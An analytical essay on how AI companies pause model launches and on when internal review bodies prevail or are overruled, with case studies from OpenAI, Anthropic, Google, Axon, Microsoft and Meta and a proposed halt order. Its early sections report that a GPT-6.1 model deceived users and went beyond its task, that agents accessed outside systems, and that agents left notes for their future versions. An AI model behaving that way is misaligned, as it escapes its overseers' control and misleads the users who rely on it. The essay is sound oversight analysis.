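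On 28 September, 25 days after launching Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on the company's own alignment tests, Jackson reported. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. The two faults are worse together because a user may not find out that a deceptive model has exceeded its instructions.

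They were also serious faults for this particular product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help. People would therefore have watched it less closely than its predecessor, even though they had more reason to.

OpenAI cancelled the launch but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the product of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Later stages shape how the model behaves, and engineers can repeat them at much lower cost. Reusing the base model was reasonable if the deception and overreach came from those later stages, but its successors could inherit these problems if they came partly from the base model.

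OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within nine weeks of the cancellation, so for customers who had expected a better model in October, the halt meant a short delay. The release alone does not show that OpenAI had fixed the faults. Showing that would require both versions' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and results on new tests that engineers had not seen while making the repair.

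Jain's explanation shows who described the problem but not who made the decision. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the cancellation, approved it or only heard about it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff stopped using GPT-6.1 themselves.

### What Anthropic paused in November

News reports differed on what Anthropic announced on 30 November. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) linked the six weeks to a model's public release. Eadicicco reported a pause in releases, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training. Nolan described the training delay as a pause in the release of the next model.

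Separate decisions affected training and release. Amodei (2026) announced them in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which covers several restrictions with different conditions. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) treats these restrictions separately.

| Activity | What Anthropic did | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
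| Pretraining the next model | Moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment by January; otherwise a longer delay |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it during further testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
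| Using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | Began an experiment with a waiting period | 14 days after the end of training |

The six-week minimum applies only to pretraining. Anthropic gave no date for resuming releases, so customers could get a new model before pretraining begins or long afterwards. Current Claude models stayed available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

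Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The release pause followed Anthropic's more specific judgment that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

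Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. These transfers could slow the company's capability research even after pretraining begins.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would do much less for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. By contrast, he expected the 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by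 about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI was advancing very quickly.

These estimates depend on an uncertain model of future progress, but the reasoning behind them is sound. If researchers can keep improving existing models during the delay, starting one training run later may slow their progress only a little.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the "delay" might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, if the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a pretend delay. Outsiders could settle the matter with Anthropic's original training schedule and records of computer use, which the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to examine.

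Constantin noted that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Under the company's safety framework, meeting that threshold requires a delay only under certain competitive conditions. Amodei described Anthropic's actions as voluntary, so this halt is weak evidence that the framework's trigger works.

The training delay and the release pause were still in force in early December. Amodei used "we" when describing the decisions, and it is not public whether he, other managers or the board made them.

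### Fixing the scope

An order to "pause the model" is too vague for the people who must carry it out. Astra was in training, testing and internal use at the same time, and OpenAI stopped only part of each. A halt order should list the activities that stop, the versions it covers and any work that may continue. It should also specify whether it covers a successor built on the same base model, as OpenAI had to decide with GPT-6.1.

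Internal use is the easiest part of a halt to leave out. A company may announce that it is withholding a dangerous model while hundreds of its own employees keep giving it access to code and passwords. This protects customers from that model but leaves the company's own systems exposed, and the Hugging Face attack showed that models in internal tests can reach outsiders too. Anthropic addressed this risk by limiting the internal use of a new model.

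Some internal work usually has to continue during a halt, because engineers can't diagnose a model without running it. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to more secure systems. The halt order can require staff to do such work in isolation. It can also name the specific tasks it permits, since a general exception for "research" would let almost everything continue.

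OpenAI also created a rule for stopping individual activities quickly. It aims for its automated monitors to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

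This rule works well when teams are in doubt, because they can stop the work without first proving that anything is wrong. An agent can still do a lot of damage in an hour, but the limit is much better than learning about an attack a week later. Monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

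### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone changes anything, the company should save the version of the model that failed, records of its reasoning and actions, the instructions it received, and the staff messages about the launch. Engineers will want to start repairs at once, but repairs can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. For example, someone who cleans up a test environment may delete the files an agent left there.

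The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model* reported that after the Hugging Face attack, fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its evidence, including any notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves. Such notes could help investigators work out whether one agent's conduct had influenced another's, but an engineer might erase them as clutter.

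A company can deactivate a model and still preserve it by keeping a secure copy. It is not public whether OpenAI kept a copy of the unreleased model it deactivated after the attack. Thieves could steal a stored model that the company considers too dangerous to use, but encryption and a short list of people with access reduce that risk. Engineers still need the faulty version after the investigation, to check that a new test can detect the fault.

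No one should be responsible for keeping evidence that might call their own conduct into question. For example, a head of product who pushed for the launch should not control the messages in which reviewers objected to it.

### Telling customers and authorities

A halt and an incident call for different messages. If a company stops a launch because a test went badly, there may be no harm to anyone outside the company, and customers mainly need to know which product is late and whether their current service will continue. If a model has already broken into someone's systems, the victims need to know immediately so they can protect themselves.

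OpenAI handled the August slowdown fairly openly. It announced the slowdown on the day it concluded that Astra might have critical capabilities, and a White House official confirmed that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing only some of its work on Astra and would eventually release it. This information was useful to customers, but it also committed the company to a release before the work was done.

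OpenAI was slower to notify some of the people its agents had affected. Jackson reported that the company seemingly did not tell Australian officials for weeks after its agents accessed medical data held by their government. During that time, the officials could not have looked for the weakness or considered whether to warn patients.

The news about GPT-6.1 came out in a *Wall Street Journal* report the day before DevDay. Anthropic's customers learned about its release pause only after it had taken effect, when Amodei described it. A business planning a product around a new model would have wanted to know earlier.

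A company may have reasons to wait a little before telling the public. A detailed account of a model's abilities may help attackers, and the company may need a day or two to understand what it has found. Neither is a good reason to keep the information from the owner of a system the model has entered, or from an official who can act on it confidentially.

### Setting the conditions for resuming

The conditions for resuming are best written before anyone has seen the results of the repair, just as a trigger for halting is best written before anyone has seen the results that might set it off. None of the four halts seems to have begun with published conditions precise enough for an outsider to check.

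In August OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had what Axios called "the right safeguards in place". It was still defining and introducing the new security requirements on 18 August, 16 days before the release. The public learned that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet a standard, but not what the standard was. Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, and its own managers may make that judgment.

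Companies have some excuse for this. When a model does something new, nobody may know at first what a good repair would look like, and a precise condition written on the first day could be wrong. But the company can still set an early deadline for writing the conditions, perhaps a week, and give the task to someone who does not need the product to launch. Anyone who later changes the conditions should have to record the reason.

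OpenAI's condition for resuming each paused research job was a good example of one that people can check. The job had to move to a system that met the new security requirements. Engineers could finish the easier moves first, so the halt ended gradually and nobody had to decide on a single day whether everything was safe.

A halt caused by a model's conduct is harder to end this way, because isolation doesn't make a deceptive model honest. A developer can retrain the model and release it under a new number without showing that its conduct has improved. The condition for ending the halt should therefore also apply to the next version. For a successor to GPT-6.1, it could require a lower rate of deception and overreach than GPT-6 Astra's, on both the original tests and new ones. Requiring only an improvement on GPT-6.1 would mean comparing the successor with a model OpenAI had already rejected.

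Anthropic's wording also suggests that pretraining will begin in January unless the company extends the delay, so an overlooked review would end the halt.

### Signing the resumption

If management chose to halt a launch, it can resume whenever it changes its mind. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ordered the August slowdown until its concerns were addressed, executives would have needed the committee's agreement before releasing Astra. The two arrangements look the same from outside during the halt, but the difference matters when a rival launches a better model and the chief executive wants to resume.

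When a halt begins, the company should name the person who will sign off on ending it. That person should not be the head of the product, who has the most to gain from resuming, or anyone junior to the person who ordered the halt. The signed document needs to cover the conditions for resuming, the evidence that the company has met them, and any objections. If the company has to leave a condition unmet, the signer should have to say so openly.

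If only one named person can end the halt, that person can become the target of all the pressure to resume. Requiring a second signature from the review body spreads the pressure and prevents either signer from ending the halt alone. If the signers deadlock, the company can send the dispute to the board with a deadline.

When asked who decided to stop, companies tend to answer "we". Journalists and regulators can ask the narrower question of who would have had to agree if the chief executive had wanted to resume the next morning. Anthropic will have an opportunity to answer that question in January.

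### A halt order for the companion chatbot

For the companion chatbot, whose memory feature needs eight weeks of repairs from 1 March 2027, the halt order could read as follows:

1. Nobody may offer the chatbot with its memory feature to anyone under 18, including in trials or under another product name. Ten named engineers may run it to find and repair the fault, using only simulated users.
2. The head of security keeps a copy of the tested version, all 1,000 test conversations and all messages about the launch. Nobody may delete them without the review body's written consent.
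3. Within two days, the company tells its business partners that the launch will not take place before 26 April. It sends the test results to the New York attorney general.
4. The conditions for launch are those in the trigger clause that the company adopted before testing began. The repaired version must pass in 5,000 new conversations.
5. The new test must also detect the fault in the old version. If it does not, the reviewers replace the test.
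6. The chair of the review body and the chief executive must both sign the resumption. If either signature is missing on 26 April, the halt continues.

The fifth item checks that the test has not become too easy. The faulty chatbot encouraged secrecy in 4% of conversations, so it should do so in about 200 of 5,000. If it does so in only two, the simulated users are probably no longer raising the subjects that provoked the fault, and a clean result for the repaired version would be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

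Executives would most resist sending the results to the attorney general, because the state might use them against the company. They may accept it more readily if the company sends the halt order with the results, because the attorney general would then learn of the danger and the decision to stop at the same time.

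## When review bodies prevailed and when they were overruled

A review body's written powers only roughly indicate what happens when it objects to a product. At Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, advisers with no formal power stopped a weapon by resigning. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without waiting for the board that was supposed to approve it.

### Products that reviewers stopped

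Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) describes some of the best-documented cases of review bodies prevailing, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google Cloud's help in deciding whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past data might repeat past discrimination. The committee also adopted a policy of refusing all work on creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on that problem.

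A more senior Google panel of over a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services that read people's emotions, partly because the same facial expression can mean different things in different cultures. Since 2015, Google had been selling a service that sorted photographs by expression, and reviewers only placed that one under review.

Early in the Covid pandemic, IBM's review board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client who wanted face recognition adapted to detect fevers and face coverings. The board thought manual checks would be enough and less intrusive. At Microsoft, reviewers spent more than two years on software that could copy a voice from a short sample. It could restore impaired people's speech but also produce fake recordings of politicians. Microsoft released it fully in February 2021, on condition that the speaker's consent was verified and that a team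 trained in company policy approved each purchase.

These panels had an advantage because many members were senior enough to refuse business on the company's behalf and most of the products were still requests or prototypes. Google gave up a possible share of a future market, which is easier than withdrawing a product that customers already expect. Reuters called the decisions vetoes but did not report whether a chief executive could have overridden them.

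Google's reviewers had much less success with Bard, the chatbot that the company hurried out in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported the following month that Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, Bard launched despite the reviewers' objection.

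### OpenAI shelves adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. The same month, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use of AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, its members objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI's system for detecting users' ages was also making mistakes.

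In March, OpenAI was still planning a text-only adult mode, Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, investors and advisers objected (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). OpenAI confirmed the hold and wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the feature, according to Android Authority. In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in force, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

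It is hard to know how much the council influenced the decision to shelve adult mode. It had only advisory power, and work continued for about two months after it unanimously objected. Its objection may have mattered more once investors also had doubts. Executives had commercial reasons to stop as well. Earlier in March they had delayed adult mode to concentrate on more important work, and in the week they shelved it they also shut down Sora, OpenAI's video app.

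### Overruled at Axon

In May 2022, Axon's AI Ethics Board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon could ignore them, so they also insisted on controls for any trial and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places. AI-assisted camera surveillance would activate them. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the chief executive, to consult the board before going public, as the board's operating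 principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they knew when they joined that they were "advisory only", and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner". Smith had argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea should be part of the public debate about school safety. But PBS reported that Axon halted the plan as the members left.

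The resignations led Axon to pause the project within days, which the vote had not done, largely because they were public and came from well-known experts. But reviewers can resign only once, and their departure left Axon with fewer internal critics. The Markup reported that the company later bought a maker of military drones.

The board's earlier successes had attracted much less attention. It had helped persuade Axon to leave face recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The decision on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch, although the police had already switched the system on.

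### Bypassed in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve launches of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that it had run a small test of an early version that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

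Nobody had told OpenAI's directors either. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a 2025 book on Altman, they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

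The rules required the joint board's approval, but Microsoft could start the test without anyone at OpenAI because it could run OpenAI's models on its own servers. People can also easily overlook that a small experiment counts as a launch, especially at a search company whose engineers test changes on the public all the time.

### Rushed before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the safety team had been given about a week to test the model, and that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing finished. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Whistleblower Network News reported that the limited testing time had worried employees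 and undermined a safety pledge OpenAI had made to the White House in July 2023.

A short test isn't necessarily a bad one, and the reviewers did reach a conclusion. But if managers have already announced a launch date, a reviewer who needs two more weeks has to ask for a delay without having found anything wrong. Many people in that position would settle for the results they have.

In 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, citing a letter by House Democrats that cites the *New York Times*. OpenAI announced in October that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors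 flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers who built the monitors knew what had happened, so the replay may overstate how well the monitors work, but it suggests that the better monitoring the employees wanted would have been useful.

### Captured at Meta

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages errors inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

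In this case the reviewers had signed off, so no manager had to overrule or avoid them. Reviewers are captured when they start to judge a product by the company's aims instead of its effect on users. Reuters reported separately that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, so reviewers would have known what kind of rules he wanted.

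The signatures alone don't prove capture, because the chief ethicist may have objected to those passages and lost the argument, or may have missed them in such a long document. Either way, anyone at Meta who asked whether the rules had passed ethical review would have heard that they had. A captured review body can do more harm than no review body, because its approval reassures people who might otherwise have checked for themselves.

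### Dissolved at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. Google planned four meetings that year but closed the council on 4 April, before the first one.

Google closed the council after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member had already withdrawn. The council had given no advice that Google might have resented. Google could have replaced James or defended her appointment, but closing the council was easier because it had no fixed term and no contract obliged Google to keep it.

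Companies more often dissolve internal teams, usually citing cost or efficiency. Fortune (2023) reported that technology companies had shrunk their AI ethics teams as they cut costs, though Google disputed this about its own. In early 2024 Google split up Gennai's Responsible Innovation team and moved most of its members elsewhere in the company. OpenAI did much the same with its Preparedness team in August 2026. Splitting up a team doesn't necessarily end its work, but it separates people who knew one another's cases and could object together.

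### Punished at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

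OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

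The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang was told the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting work and the IT department had never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

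Both sides may be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work that executives dislike. OpenAI has good reason to protect its valuable secrets. Disappearing messages would make it equally hard for the company to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one. But OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether the misconduct was serious. Twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

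The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. The work with METR did not end, and on 16 November OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The effect on those employees is harder to see, because objections they decide not to raise leave no record.

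OpenAI had faced a similar accusation two years earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, wrote a memo arguing that the company needed better protection against spies, and shared it with the board after a security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo. OpenAI later dismissed him, but denied that his security concerns were the reason. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who go public after internal channels have failed (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)).

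### Telling the failures apart

An auditor or journalist can look for a different sign of each failure, but most of the signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | The launch goes ahead and nobody has answered the objection in writing | The company changed the product to meet the objection |
| Bypassed | The approval is missing, or its date is later than the product's first use | The change was too small to need approval under the written rule |
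| Rushed | The company announced the date before testing ended, and late results did not move it | Reviewers had tested nearly finished versions for months |
| Captured | Reviewers approve almost everything, including rules that most outsiders would reject at once | Product teams repair faults before the review |
| Dissolved | The body has no fixed term or budget, and nobody inherits its open cases | Another named body has taken over each of its duties |
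| Punished | Reviewers lose their jobs soon after objecting, without specific written reasons | The company has dismissed other staff for the same conduct |

Dates are the most useful evidence because they are hard to reinterpret. Without having to judge whether GPT-4's enhancements were safe, Toner discovered that two of the three approvals did not exist. Capture is the hardest failure to detect from records because the paperwork is complete. To test for it, an auditor could give the reviewers an invented proposal with a serious fault and see whether they approve it.

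### A legal power that staff rejected

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, one of the strongest powers a board can have, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Besides loyalty, many had a financial motive, because a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion was now in doubt. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

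WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis did not concern a launch, but problems with safety review had contributed to the distrust. According to Hagey, the India test and the missing approvals were among the things that had made directors doubt what Altman told them.

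The OpenAI board's 2023 vote to remove Sam Altman is still the clearest test of what happens when staff and investors refuse to accept a decision that a board has the right to make. No court overturned the vote. The directors gave way because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its employees. A board that halts a launch also depends on staff and investors, since engineers have to carry out the halt and investors have to keep funding the company while it lasts.

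But employees would lose much less from a halt. If a product comes out eight weeks late, they keep their chief executive and most of the value of their shares, and some of them will probably agree with the reviewers. The directors in 2023 also gave staff almost no explanation, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors whose reasons they hadn't heard. Directors who could show employees a failed test would be in a much stronger position. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general have since made the Safety and Security Committee's authority harder to take away, but employees can still leave.

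### What ethics staff report about their authority

Interviews with ethics staff give a better idea of their ordinary work than crises and dismissals, which are rare. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found that the companies' ethics policies had little connection with what product teams did. The interviewees had little authority to require anything, so they had to win support for their work one team at a time, as entrepreneurs do.

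The study identified three obstacles. Product teams organised their work around launches, so ethical concerns seemed to get in the way. Companies rewarded measurable progress, and ethics staff could seldom quantify the harm they had prevented. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns therefore took on much of the risk themselves, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

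In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues looked beyond ethics specialists, surveying 115 people who worked in software and interviewing 21, across five continents and many kinds of organisation. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Most could recognise an ethical problem without help, but even fairly senior engineers often lacked the power to solve it. Some held back because they could not afford to lose their income or depended on their employer for a visa. The study concludes that training people to spot ethical problems is not enough without more collective power to act on them.

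Neither sample was random, so the studies can't show how often reviewers lose. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to talk to a researcher, and an interviewee who lost an argument may not know all the reasons for the decision. But the findings agree closely with the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* and with most of the studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues surveyed. It is unlikely that so many researchers all happened to find only discontented people.

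The studies also help explain why formal powers matter. An ethics specialist who relies on persuasion can have influence for years through a sympathetic product manager, then lose that influence when the manager changes jobs. Good relationships still help a reviewer who has written authority to delay a launch, but the reviewer can act without them.

### What the public record leaves out

Press coverage makes review look less effective than it is, because successful objections rarely become news. The public did not learn of the lending project that Google refused until Reuters reported it nearly a year later. Alex Spinelli of LivePerson, a company that makes customer service chatbots, told Fortune (2021) that he had cancelled AI projects there and at earlier employers over ethical concerns, but he declined to name those employers. Clients don't want to read that a supplier found their idea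 unethical, and a company gains little by describing a harmful product it nearly built. Many successes are also too small to report, such as a filter that engineers tightened before anyone else saw the product.

The same secrecy hides failures. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they offered few details, as would be expected under such agreements. The public heard about Meta's chatbot rules only because someone leaked them. It hears even less about reviewers who approved something against their better judgment, or who stopped objecting after a colleague lost a job. Successes may also fail long after reporters have moved on, as Axon's decision on face recognition did.

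When a success becomes public, the company itself is often the source. Reuters learned of the decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM from executives who ran ethics programmes and had an interest in showing that the programmes worked. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that internal committees would be an excellent solution if they became transparent and independent, but did not think this was realistic.

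In an invented example, two companies each make 100 serious findings in a year. At the first, reviewers stop 90 launches and executives overrule them on the other 10. Five of the overruled cases leak, and the company publicises two of the halts. At the second, reviewers stop only 10 launches and executives overrule them on the other 90. Because of strict confidentiality agreements, only five of those cases leak, and the company also publicises two halts. An outsider would see two halts and five overrulings at each company, and could tell the companies apart only with a list of every serious finding and what was done about it.

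## Designing a review body that can stop a launch

The failures at Google, Axon and Microsoft came partly from gaps in written rules. Google's outside council had no fixed term, Axon's advisers could do nothing stronger than resign, and Microsoft could release an unapproved model to the public without anyone else's agreement. A company can close most of these gaps when it sets up a review body, before any product is in dispute. But each rule places some burden on the company, and one that adopts only the least burdensome rules will probably end up with another board that can only advise.

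### Choosing members and keeping them

If the chief executive chooses the reviewers, they know they have to please him or her. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that a special committee choose the first members and that the members then choose their successors. This stops executives from gradually changing the body's direction by filling vacancies, but it also lets a small group repeat its mistakes for years. Giving independent directors the right to reject candidates, but not to propose them, could correct for that.

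The paper would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of their decisions. Executives who want to remove a member can usually find another reason, so the company should also have to pay when it removes someone. Its contract with an outside member can promise to pay the member's fees for the rest of the term if the company dismisses the member or closes the body.

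Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice. Renewable terms let a company keep good reviewers, but a member whose term is about to end has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. A single term of four or five years removes that reason, though the company may be stuck with a poor reviewer. Employees on the body also have a reason to avoid conflict, because they will return to ordinary jobs under managers whose launches they delayed. The independent directors could set these employees' pay during the term and for a year afterwards.

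### Money, documents and time

Meta's Oversight Board had $20 million a year, which Meta paid into a trust several years in advance so that it could not cut the money after an unwelcome decision. Axon paid its ethics advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, and scheduled two official meetings a year. Experts who meet twice a year can comment on a company's plans, but they can't examine a product that changes every week. A review body with real power needs at least a few full-time staff who can run their own tests.

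A company can mislead its reviewers without lying. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes how it might delay documents, overemphasise good news or hide an important fact in a long report. Reviewers therefore need the right to question any employee, read raw test results and use the unreleased product, although this access raises the risk of leaks and takes up engineers' time. In a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett recommended another source of information, a team of auditors who report to the board of directors and work independently of senior management.

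The reviewers' guaranteed time should start when they receive the final version. Engineers will dislike this because a late change restarts the review period, and some late changes will make the product safer. The company can reduce the problem by defining in advance which small changes don't restart it. It should also wait until the reviewers have finished before announcing a launch date, so that they don't face the pressure OpenAI's testers faced before GPT-4o.

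### Silence, votes and overrides

Under US drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency orders a hold. This default protects companies from slow officials, but an overworked reviewer can let a dangerous study through by doing nothing. A major AI launch should therefore require the review body's explicit approval. For minor updates, the company could reasonably treat five working days without a response as consent.

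The default also determines what happens when the body lacks a quorum. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a body towards inaction. If launches need the body's approval, inaction blocks them, so executives will want members to attend. If launches go ahead unless the body objects, inaction lets them through, so executives benefit when members are absent.

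The number of objections needed to hold a launch matters more than it may seem. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous product and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Objections needed | Dangerous products held | Safe products held |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 1% |
| Five (unanimity) | 8% | Almost none |

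Requiring an ordinary majority to stop a launch would let through almost a third of the dangerous products, while allowing a single objection to stop it would hold two in five of the safe ones. Requiring two objections is a good compromise unless false alarms are very expensive. Real reviewers read the same reports and influence one another, so the second and third objections add less evidence than the table suggests. They would judge more independently if they wrote down their views before discussing them.

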